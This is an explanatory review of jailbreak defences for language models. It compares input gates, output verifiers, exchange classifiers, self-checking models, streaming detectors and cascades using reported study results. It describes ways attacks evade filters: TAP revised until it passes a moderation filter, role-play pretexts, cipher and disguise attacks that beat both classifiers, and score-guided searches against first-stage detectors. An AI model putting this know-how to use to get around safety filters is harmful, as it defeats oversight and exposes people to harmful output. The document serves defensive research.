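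o3 is a more serious candidate. It usually flagged over 90% of attack prompts, and with TAP on Mistral-7B it let through one successful attack in 100, so the best possible verifier could have stopped only that one. The price was a false-positive rate of 14% on the harmless counterparts, compared with 6% for Llama Guard and 5% for OpenAI's moderation service. These rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because few users ask about subjects as close to the forbidden ones as these test prompts do.

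For TAP on Mistral-7B, the number of successful attacks that got past each gate was:

| Gate | Successful attacks missed, per 100 sent |
|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 71 |
| OpenAI moderation | 28 |
| Llama Guard | 12 |
| GradSafe | 11 |
| o3 | 1 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0 |

This is the headroom among these attacks, and it varies far more between gates than r does between most verifiers. An operator using OpenAI's moderation service as a gate is left with 28 harmful drafts, and running the same service on the outputs would stop about one of them.

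### A direct measurement

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, measured r directly. They sent jailbreak prompts to ChatGLM3-6B, an old and weakly protected open model, and used an automated judge to select the prompts that drew unsafe responses. They then counted how many of these prompts the input filter missed, and how many of those the output filter caught.

| Detector on both sides | Missed by the gate | Gate's misses caught at the output | Caught by either |
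|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Chang and colleagues built GuardrailAgent, a system in which AI agents compare prompts and responses with a growing library of known attacks. They say its output agent provides "effective secondary protection". That description is generous, because the agent raised the overall detection rate only from 86.3% to 88.5%.

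The 3.1% for OpenAI's moderation service is close to the 3% estimated from TAP in the other study. Llama Guard's 13.7% is well below the 31% to 66% in the table above, and it is hard to say why because the version, target model, judge and mix of attacks all differed. A judge that counts milder answers as unsafe, for example, would leave the output filter with subtler drafts to catch.

Chang and colleagues also tested AutoDefense, a group of AI agents that reads only responses. It caught 47.3% of the harmful ones, but this isn't an estimate of r because the test included easy attacks that a gate would have removed.

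A verifier can also improve the input gate over time, a benefit that r doesn't measure. When GuardrailAgent's output agent catches a jailbreak that the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to the input agent's library. The input agent started with an empty library, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The method works best for attacks that reuse a template and much less well for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more. It also depends on the output agent catching at least some examples of each attack.

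### Commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including some for AI systems, and so has an interest in showing that the platforms' own filters leave gaps. The team finished its tests before 10 March 2025.

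Unit 42 used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench. Human reviewers had judged that all the jailbreak prompts had worked before. Unit 42 ran the same language model on every platform and set every filter to its strictest level.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts blocked at input (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Responses then blocked at output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
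| Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Responses to harmless prompts blocked at output | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The output filters blocked only three responses across three platforms, but they had little harmful output to catch because the model itself refused most of what got past the input filters. On Platform 3, nine jailbreak prompts got through and none produced a harmful answer, so the output filter had nothing to stop.

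Unit 42 then switched the input filters off and sent all 123 jailbreak prompts to the model, which refused 109, leaving 14 harmful drafts on each platform. The output filters on Platforms 1, 2 and 3 stopped 9 (64%), 13 (93%) and 8 (57%) of them. Unit 42 concludes that output filters may not reliably catch harmful content when the model's own training fails. This is fair for Platforms 1 and 3, but Platform 2's filter missed only one draft. With 14 drafts per platform, each one changes the catch rate by about seven percentage points, so the differences between the platforms could easily be due to chance.

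These percentages aren't r either, because no gate had removed the easier attacks. The run with both kinds of filter would be the right one for estimating r, but it has too few harmful drafts. Unit 42 reports that on Platform 1 five of the missed prompts produced harmful content for the user and that the output filter blocked two other responses. Taken at face value, these figures mean the filter stopped two of seven harmful drafts, or 29%. However, Platform 1's counts of 65 blocked prompts and 51 missed prompts add up to 116 instead of 123.

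Role play, such as asking the model to answer as a security expert, was common among the prompts that beat the filters. It appeared in 42 of the 51 prompts that Platform 1's input filter missed. In the run without input filters, it also appeared in all six prompts that beat Platform 3's output filter and most of the five that beat Platform 1's. Role play seems to help prompts get past both kinds of filter, but the evidence is weak because Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 123 prompts used it, and many published jailbreaks do.

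Output filters did better on harmless prompts. They blocked at most 2 responses in 1,000, while input filters blocked up to 131 prompts, and Platform 3's input filter wrongly flagged 95 maths questions as attacks. The output filters' low rate makes the 0.1% false-positive rate assumed for the verifier in the million-request example realistic, at least for everyday requests.

### Newer filters and newer models

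Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested newer filters in combination. Their gate used Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges text against a written policy. Their verifier used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which read the response together with the prompt. The target models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, were again old, but each of the five attacks had 5 to 80 attempts at each harmful goal and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

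The gate alone cut attack success by 82.3% on average, the verifier alone by 83.7%, and the two together by 94.6%. Adding the verifier to the gate reduced the remaining attack success by about 69%, from 17.7% of the original rate to 5.4%. If the two filters' misses had been independent, about 2.9% would have remained. The verifier may have caught more than 69% of individual harmful drafts, because these averages come from attacks with repeated attempts, and a goal counted as protected only if the verifier stopped every harmful draft for it.

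That is slightly higher than the best Llama Guard estimate in the table for Xin and colleagues' tests (66%). o3 did better in the same tests with PAIR on Mistral-7B, where it missed 27% of the prompts but almost none of the attacks got past both of its checks. Several things could explain Luo and Han's result. The gate and verifier used different detectors, and the verifier had two, both of which read the prompt as well as the response. Luo and Han didn't vary these one at a time.

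In the same study, adding WildGuard to the gate instead of building a verifier raised the cut in attack success from 82.3% to 94.2%, almost the same as the 94.6% with the verifier. However, the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, as scored by an automated judge, fell by 9.9% with the larger gate and 7.8% with the gate and verifier. WildGuard alone was somewhat more effective on prompts (79.9%) than on prompt and response pairs (70.8%).

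Luo and Han then tried the combination on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It cut attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%, but rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded to trigger filters. Without filters, neither model rejected any. The paper doesn't report results for the same gate alone on these models, so the verifier's share of the benefit is unknown. A lighter pair of detectors that screened only prompts cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% while rejecting 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

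*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports a less favourable result, also with a recent detector. Jev reviewed only drafts whose prompts had mid-range scores. Its review reduced answers to harmful prompts from 47 to 40 of 720 but raised refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 10 of 250. A person who checked the 13 blocked responses judged six of them safe. The target model was very small, and the harmful prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks.

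### Attackers who can test against the filter

In all the results so far, the attackers ignored the filters. Xin and colleagues also tried a version of TAP that kept revising its prompt until the response both satisfied the judge and passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Ordinary TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time against Mistral-7B with the filter in place and 97.6% without it. The modified version succeeded 88.3% of the time, and took 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0.

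The filter thus prevented most successes by attackers who didn't know about it but few by those who did. Xin and colleagues stress that it still made jailbreaking take more effort, but an automated attack can easily run an extra round and a half unless the operator limits attempts or closes accounts after repeated flags. A stronger filter might hold up better. The experiment tested only one, which had a low output detection rate against ordinary TAP.

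Output filters can do far better when the operator knows exactly what they must block. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that compares each response with a fixed list of secret values, and none of 15,000 attacks got a secret past it. Every other defence the paper tested eventually failed. Like other rules, this filter works only for content with a known form, so the result is little evidence of how well verifiers catch phishing emails or weapon instructions.

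### How far the older targets limit the findings

Nearly all the estimates of r come from models that were weak by 2026 standards. Chang and colleagues chose models because their internal protection was weak, and Luo and Han picked Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because attacks succeed against them often enough to show differences between filters. In their pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, the attacks rarely worked.

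The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo don't supply the missing data. Only one valid Llama Guard row for these models shows near-total attack success. In that row, the attack worked on GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time, but the gate flagged every prompt, so there were no missed prompts for an output filter to catch.

The few harmful drafts that a current model still writes could be easier or harder for a verifier to catch. A more capable model gives more complete and explicit answers, which should be easier to recognize than the vague text that a 7B model often produces. But an attack that gets past a well-trained model probably has a convincing pretext, and the answer may look as legitimate as the request did. None of these studies shows which effect is larger. The value of c, however, is clearly much lower for models that refuse more.

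An operator who uses one general-purpose detector on both sides could reasonably plan with values of r from about 14% to 66%, the range for Llama Guard in the two studies. In the million-request example, where a gate with 95% recall leaves 20 harmful drafts, the verifier would stop between 3 and 13 of them. It would refuse the same 989 legitimate requests whatever the value of r, or between about 75 and 360 for each harmful response it stopped.

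## Choosing what the verifier reads

In the tests by Xin and colleagues, the output filters read each response without its prompt. A verifier can also read the prompt and the earlier conversation, and some researchers train the model to check its own draft before it answers. These designs differ in which harmful drafts they can recognize and how often they repeat the gate's mistakes.

### The response alone

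A pretext in the prompt, such as the claim that a phishing email is for staff training, can't mislead a verifier that doesn't read the prompt. This design therefore shares the fewest weaknesses with the gate, although the two may have been trained on the same examples.

A verifier that reads only the response also has much less to read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot. The inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the responses about 600.

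But some harmful responses can be understood only alongside their prompts. The routine-looking note to an accounts clerk is a mild example, and a determined attacker can ask for an answer worded to hide its subject from anyone who hasn't read the request. More training on responses wouldn't help much with these, because the response doesn't contain the information the verifier needs.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

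Sharma and colleagues built two classifiers for Anthropic's models, one that reads only the input and one that reads only the output. Training started from a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows questions about household products or school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known jailbreak techniques.

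Adding the examples generated from the list of allowed content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest without blocking more legitimate users.

Because the output classifier didn't receive the prompt, Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code with the model or otherwise make the answer impossible to understand without the prompt. Such a request may contain nothing dangerous, but the output classifier couldn't judge the answer to it. The gate thus covers the verifier's main weakness, as in the earlier example of two detectors with opposite strengths. The drawback is that the gate is instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, even if the message is harmless, so it may also block someone who is just making a puzzle.

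The output classifier gives a new score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, judging from the part written so far. If y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the classifier learns to estimate

p(y = 1 | first k tokens)

for every k up to the full length. Training compares each of these estimates with the label of the complete response and adds up the errors. In use, the system stops the response as soon as a score passes the threshold.

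The system can't take back a decision to stop, so the highest score so far determines whether it stops. Training on that score alone can be unstable because only one token in each response then provides feedback. The team therefore began with each token's own score and gradually shifted to the highest score so far over the first three quarters of training.

In the team's comparison, classifiers that gave their verdict as a word were more accurate than classifiers that produced a score at each token, though the gap was smaller for outputs than for inputs. The team still chose the token-scoring type for outputs because it made streaming simpler to build.

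### How well the 2025 system worked

The study's best-known results come from different versions of the system. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version, a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be usable in a product.

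A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests with unfamiliar attacks, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The 86% is high partly because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They blocked 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that the model itself would have answered, so the added refusals probably affect mostly people with a legitimate interest in chemistry.

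The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the computing cost. The estimate is based on token prices and assumes that the output classifier reads complete responses instead of streaming them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how much each part of the prototype contributed, using a random sample of the testers' prompts. Of these attacks, 14% succeeded without classifiers, 2% with the input classifier alone, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about 75% of the otherwise successful attacks that got past the gate (r), or between 63% and 82% allowing for rounding. That is better than any of the Llama Guard estimates, but it comes from the version that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so an operator with normal thresholds shouldn't expect to match it.

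The comparison gives no success rate for the output classifier alone. The appendix does offer two explanations for why the output classifier, surprisingly, did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The attacks were unfamiliar only in their prompts, which the output classifier never sees. Some of them also seem to have made the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. Any verifier that reads only responses has the advantage of not seeing the prompt, since a new way of asking doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer.

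### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that got past both classifiers by disguising the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of disguise usually makes the model less capable, though how much varies widely between attacks. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Attackers could probably find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

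The team chose an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt and the earlier conversation. It first classifies the prompt alone, as a gate would, and then continues to classify the exchange as the model writes. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training, so a single detector served as both the gate and the verifier.

Cunningham and colleagues invited testers to attack this system and a version of the older one with separate classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

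| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that got answers to all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost of the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier had about half the rate of vulnerabilities and refused about half as many real requests, but used about 50% more compute. The counts are too small to support firm conclusions. If the two systems were equally robust, a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

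Two later exchange-based systems support the result. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one system and a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the other. All three exchange-based systems together had eight in about 993,000 queries, and this difference from the older design is harder to attribute to chance. But the later systems also used newer classifiers, and the team had changed some of the questions and rewards.

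The two systems in the table also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They may be right, and it isn't obvious which system the difference would favor. A newer model might refuse more attacks, but it might also give more detailed answers to the ones it doesn't refuse.

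A more serious problem is that the model reading the outputs changed too. The exchange system replaced the small internal model that had checked responses with the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why the cost went up. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so part of the improvement could come from the larger model rather than from adding the prompt. A fairer test would give Haiku 3.5 the responses alone and then the same responses with their prompts.

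### When the prompt misleads the verifier

Reading the prompt can also make a verifier worse. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check their own drafts, but its experiments also happen to include a good test of this. Llama Guard 3 served as a response filter and as one of the judges that decided whether the final responses were harmful. It read each response with the attacker's disguised prompt when filtering, and with the plain request behind the disguise when judging.

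The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The last column is the share of harmful responses that the filter removed, calculated from the other two.

| Prompts | Harmful without the filter | Harmful with the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR prompts written for another model | 76% | 53% | 30% |
| Persuasion and role play | 50% | 40% | 20% |
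| Nested fictional scenes | 62% | 15% | 77% |

On plain requests, the filter and the judge read the same text, so the filter removed everything the judge would have flagged. On the PAIR prompts, it removed only 30%. The detector was the same, so the disguised prompts seem to have kept it from flagging content it would otherwise have flagged.

Some of the disagreement may come from the judge's errors. Cao and colleagues found cases in which the judge flagged an obvious refusal because the request next to it was so harmful. But a separate judge that wasn't used for filtering gave much the same pattern, with 87%, 36%, 30% and 82% removed.

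A convincing pretext can therefore fool both the gate and an exchange classifier, so adding the prompt to an off-the-shelf verifier won't automatically make it more robust. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic trained its classifiers on many disguised requests, whereas Llama Guard is a general-purpose detector.

A verifier that receives both texts may also learn to ignore the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that in typical collections of responses, nearly every harmful one is harmful from its first token, so a detector can score well by judging the prompt alone. Such a verifier would be nearly useless behind a prompt gate, even if its advertised recall were high. An operator can check for this by testing the verifier on harmful prompts paired with refusals. If it flags many of the refusals, it is mostly judging the prompts.

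Running an exchange classifier alongside a response-only one would cover both weaknesses, but it would take more computing and would probably raise more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues mention this combination but didn't test it.

They did find another way to make detectors less alike, which was to use a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes). On jailbreak attempts, scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, even though the probe had learned from the same exchanges. Probes take almost no extra compute, and *Kelp* (2025) uses a similar approach to check responses while the model writes them. But using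 a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model from another developer doesn't have.

### Models that check their own drafts

Cao and colleagues' method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to act as its own verifier. The model first summarizes, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give. It then compares the summary with its safety policies and either writes the full answer or refuses. The operator hides the summary and the check from the user.

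The idea is that the purpose of a disguised request often becomes clear once the model starts to answer. The team created about 80,000 training examples by having an uncensored model answer harmful requests and other models write the summaries and safety analyses. Training on as few as 500 examples worked almost as well.

On another set of harmful requests, sent plainly and through seven kinds of attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 35% of the time on average. Llama Guard as a response filter reduced this to 13%, and Answer-Then-Check reduced it to 4%. A version that also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for safe and useful behaviour, reduced it to 0.4%. These figures come from a judge that was not used in training.

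Most of the self-check's lead over the Llama Guard filter came from training on three of the attack methods used in the tests. When Cao and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, without those examples, it gave harmful responses 12% of the time, compared with under 5% with them and 13% for the filter. Even without the examples, the self-check did much better than ordinary safety training on similar data (21%), so drafting an answer first does seem to help.

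A self-check also relies on the same model to read the persuasive prompt, write the draft and judge it. Across four sets of prompts, it approved a harmful summary in 2.4% of cases on average and in 8% at worst. In that worst case, about 10% of the attacks succeeded overall, so mistaken approvals could explain most of the failures. Cao and colleagues note that attacks which fooled the check also beat other defences, and take this as a sign that those attacks are simply hard. For an operator, though, this means a second detector may well miss them too.

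A self-check is also limited because the model checks a summary instead of the response itself. The summary might say that the answer will explain the warning signs of phishing, while the full answer includes a complete phishing email, ready to send. A separate verifier could still catch the email. In the headroom formula, then, a self-check mostly lowers c, the share of missed attacks that lead to a harmful draft.

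A self-checking model has some advantages over a separate detector. When someone asks about self-harm, a filter can only block the response, while a self-checking model can write a supportive one. In 70% to 82% of such cases, an AI judge preferred the self-checking models' replies to those of the same base models behind a Llama Guard filter. The self-checking models also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts that are worded to sound dangerous.

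The extra writing made Qwen2.5-7B about a third slower on a set of maths problems, which took 77 seconds instead of 58. On harmful requests it was almost four times as fast, because it refused early instead of writing a long answer. Cao and colleagues also trained a version that skips the check for ordinary questions, which finished the maths problems in 62 seconds. But that version relies on the prompt to identify ordinary questions, so a harmful request that is disguised well enough might avoid the check.

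Operators who can't retrain their model can't use this method. They could ask the model to review its own answer, but the finding that open models missed most of their own errors suggests this wouldn't help much.

### Streaming or holding the whole draft

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it, which is impossible if the verifier waits for the complete draft. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 600-token response takes 12 seconds to write, and the user would see nothing until the model had finished and the verifier had approved the text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the choice as either accepting this delay or showing text before the verdict, when the user may already be reading something harmful.

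Holding the draft until it is complete is safer, because the verifier can judge the whole text and users see none of a rejected draft. A streaming verifier judges incomplete text. *FreoStream* (2026) gives this as the reason streaming detectors block more sensitive but harmless answers and miss more attacks.

Both errors happen because harmful and harmless responses can start the same way. A lesson on recognizing phishing and an actual phishing email might both open with a paragraph on how criminals imitate IT departments. A detector that stops the response there cuts off the lesson, but one that waits for more text may let part of the email through.

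Training can make this worse. Suppose half of the training responses with a certain opening turn out to be harmful. A detector trained to predict the label of the complete response will then score that opening at 50%, even though the opening itself is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight during training to the tokens their probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without a large penalty. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one odd word could stop a whole response.

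Sharma and colleagues measured how much harmful information gets out before a streaming classifier reacts. On 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, their later system blocked 96.7% when it could read the complete text. For each response that the output classifier had caught, they then kept only the text that streaming would have shown before stopping. An AI judge found this text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The test on complete text had left 3.3% of attempts unblocked, so counting these partial answers raises the number of failures by at least a third. The 1.17% figure assumes that the stream stops immediately, but a bug in the prototype let up to 128 more tokens through.

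Newer detectors react a little faster. *Predict, Don't React* introduces StreamGuard, which tries to predict whether the rest of a response will be harmful. On one streaming test, it flagged 95.1% of harmful responses and stepped in on time for 92.6%. A strict version of Qwen3Guard, a competing detector, flagged 92.1% and stepped in on time for 89.9%. If each pair of figures covers the same responses, both detectors flagged between two and three in every 100 harmful responses too late.

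How much a late stop matters depends on the kind of harm. Half a phishing email is of limited use to a scammer, who would still have to finish it. But a single line is enough to leak a password, and it might be enough to supply the missing detail in a dangerous procedure. Attackers can also try again and combine the fragments, so an operator who streams responses should count partial answers as failures when testing.

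As a middle course, *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence as soon as the model finishes it and shows only those that pass. The user waits for one sentence at a time instead of the whole answer, and the detector never judges a partial sentence. *SentGuard* can still release a harmless-looking sentence that turns out to be the first step of something harmful.

Many responses don't need streaming. If a program will process the answer, or if the user will read a drafted email only once it is finished, a few seconds of delay matter little and the verifier can read the whole response first. An operator could also stream ordinary conversations and hold responses for checking only on subjects where even a partial answer would be dangerous.

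## Choosing which drafts are checked and what a flag does

A verifier can stop only the drafts it checks, and running a large detector on every draft takes a lot of compute. Many operators therefore use a detector that needs less compute to choose which drafts the verifier checks. However accurate the verifier is, it cannot stop a bad draft that the first detector misses.

### Three ways to route drafts

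The headroom formula assumes the simplest arrangement, in which the gate blocks the prompts it flags and the verifier checks every draft the model writes for the rest. The verifier can then catch attacks that the gate misses, because it checks the drafts written in response to them.

In a prompt cascade, the gate flags suspicious prompts but doesn't block them. The model answers every prompt, and the verifier checks only the drafts whose prompts were flagged. When the gate misses an attack, the harmful draft reaches the user unchecked, however accurate the verifier is.

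In an exchange cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks the prompt and also the response as the model writes it, and escalates suspicious exchanges to a detector that uses more. Most traffic goes through only the first detector. (Han used "cascade" differently, for a series of checks that every answer has to pass.) *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a lightweight layer quickly rejected most candidates and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. According to *Exstill* (2026), the systems that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described for screening live traffic all follow this general pattern.

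### The limit that the first stage sets

Let R₁ be the share of harmful drafts that the first stage escalates, and R₂ the share of those that the second stage stops. Then

overall recall = R₁ × R₂

Overall recall can't exceed R₁, because R₂ is at most 1. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful drafts and the second stops 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that to 95%.

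False-positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the main attraction of a cascade. If the first stage escalates 10% of legitimate exchanges and the second wrongly stops 0.5% of those, only 0.05% of legitimate exchanges end in a refusal.

The table compares the arrangements on the million-request example, which had 1,000 attacks, a gate with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and a model that answers 40% of attacks. Neither cascade blocks prompts in advance, so the model writes 400 harmful drafts instead of 20. The table assumes that the verifier stops 50% of the harmful drafts from attacks the gate missed, but 90% of the more obvious ones that a first stage escalates. It also assumes that the verifier wrongly stops 5% of the legitimate drafts in the prompt cascade, because prompts that look suspicious often get answers that do too. The exchange cascade's first stage escalates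 98% of harmful drafts and 10% of legitimate ones.

| | Drafts the verifier reads | Harmful responses delivered | Delivered if the verifier had perfect recall | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks, no verifier | 0 | 20 | – | 9,990 |
| Gate blocks, verifier reads all other drafts | 989,000 | 10 | 0 | 10,979 |
| Prompt cascade | 11,000 | 58 | 20 | 500 |
| Exchange cascade | 100,000 | 47 | 8 | 500 |

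An operator who turns a blocking gate into a prompt cascade therefore makes the service less safe. Harmful responses rise from 20 to 58, because the verifier lets through some attacks that the gate used to block. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the model is likely to refuse more of the obvious attacks. In return, about 9,500 legitimate users get an answer that the gate would have denied them. This gain in utility may well be worthwhile if the gate blocks too much and the harm is mild.

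The operator can recover some safety by setting the gate to flag more exchanges, since a flag no longer means a refusal. But the cascade matches the old blocking gate only if R₁ × R₂ is at least the old gate's recall. If R₂ is 90%, the cascade can't match a gate that blocked 95% of attacks, even if it escalates every exchange.

A compromise is to block the prompts with the highest scores, pass those with the lowest, and have the verifier read only the drafts in between. Majhi and colleagues describe the middle band in their GuardChain system with a margin δ around the threshold τ. The first detector settles a case itself unless its score s satisfies

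|s − τ| < δ

A wider band misses fewer attacks but increases running time. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes most of the running time. A band only helps with attacks that the first detector scores near the threshold. GuardChain's small classifier passed most unfamiliar attacks with high confidence, so a somewhat wider band would not have escalated them.

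### Attacks that the first stage has never seen

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured the limits of the first stage in detecting attacks on websites. A fast detector checks every web request, closes most as harmless and escalates the rest to a slow examiner, such as a large language model or a person. They allowed the detector to escalate 5% of harmless requests. They left out one kind of attack at a time when training the detector and setting its thresholds, to see how it would handle a new kind.

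One of these was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that a website isn't meant to share. A small language model trained as a detector escalated nearly all such attacks when its training data included similar ones. Without such examples, it escalated only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, so a perfect examiner behind it would still have missed between a fifth and a half. The detector also gave 37% to 60% of these attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks.

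Jev, the detector from the earlier prompt-gate tests, and Clef, a similar one from Cloudflare, did much better. Both escalated at least 97.6% of every kind of attack without any training by the team, although their developers may have trained them on these public attacks. When the team allowed only 0.1% of harmless requests to be escalated, Jev's rate fell to between 82% and 97%, and Clef's to between 68% and 91%.

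The percentages won't carry over from web requests to chatbot conversations, but a prompt detector trained on known jailbreaks plausibly has the same trouble with new ones. In a cascade, nobody would notice, because no other detector checks the traffic that the first stage closes. An operator can check for this by sending a small random sample of the closed traffic to the second stage, but using test attacks will be much faster because normal traffic contains so few attacks.

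Attackers can target the first stage directly. An automated search guided by Jev's scores got 43% of attacks past it within 300 attempts each. But Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. When Kisielewicz and colleagues resent the successful requests, Jev escalated them 60% of the time.

### A second chance at a missed prompt

A first stage that reads the whole exchange, rather than only the prompt, can escalate an attack whose prompt looked harmless if the answer reveals it. In the example, 380 of the 400 harmful drafts can be recognized from their prompts alone, and the first stage is assumed to recognize 12 of the remaining 20 from their answers. That makes 392 of 400, the 98% in the table.

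Cunningham and colleagues saw this with attacks that scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt and ask the model to put them back together. The model often does so as it starts to answer, and the result resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block.

A persuasive pretext can mislead this kind of detector too, but a weakened second chance is still better than having none, as with a prompt cascade.

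### The Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade

Anthropic's first exchange classifier was more robust than the older pair of separate classifiers but cost 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a cheaper exchange classifier in front of a new version of it. They built the new version from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the cheaper classifier from an internal model about a third of the size.

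The first classifier uses little compute and checks all traffic. The team set its threshold loosely enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks Anthropic had collected in its own testing, accepting that it would also flag many harmless exchanges. A false flag at this stage leads only to a second check, so a fairly weak model is good enough. About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, which had a much stricter threshold. On its own, the second classifier would have flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The whole system refused 0.036% of Anthropic's production traffic, or about one in 280 of the exchanges that the first stage escalated.

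This system cost 5.4 times less to run than the first exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The newer second-stage model and its more efficient software would have cut the cost to a third even if that model had read everything. The cascade then roughly halved the remaining cost.

Any further large saving had to come from a cheaper first-stage classifier. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 100, the first stage costs about 33, and running the larger one on a tenth of the traffic adds 10. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, which is the share the team reports. Escalating nothing would reduce the total only from 43 to 33.

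### Probes as the first stage

A probe, the simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, is about as cheap as a detector can be. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so this sum is the only extra work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

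The team tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get information about biological, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons. The probe stopped more attacks than the cheap classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions than either classifier. These false positives would be a serious problem if a flag led directly to a refusal, but they matter much less when it only escalates the exchange.

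In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange while the model writes, and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. The final score combines both stages' scores, so the second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, which leans towards harmful. The team combined the two scores because probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

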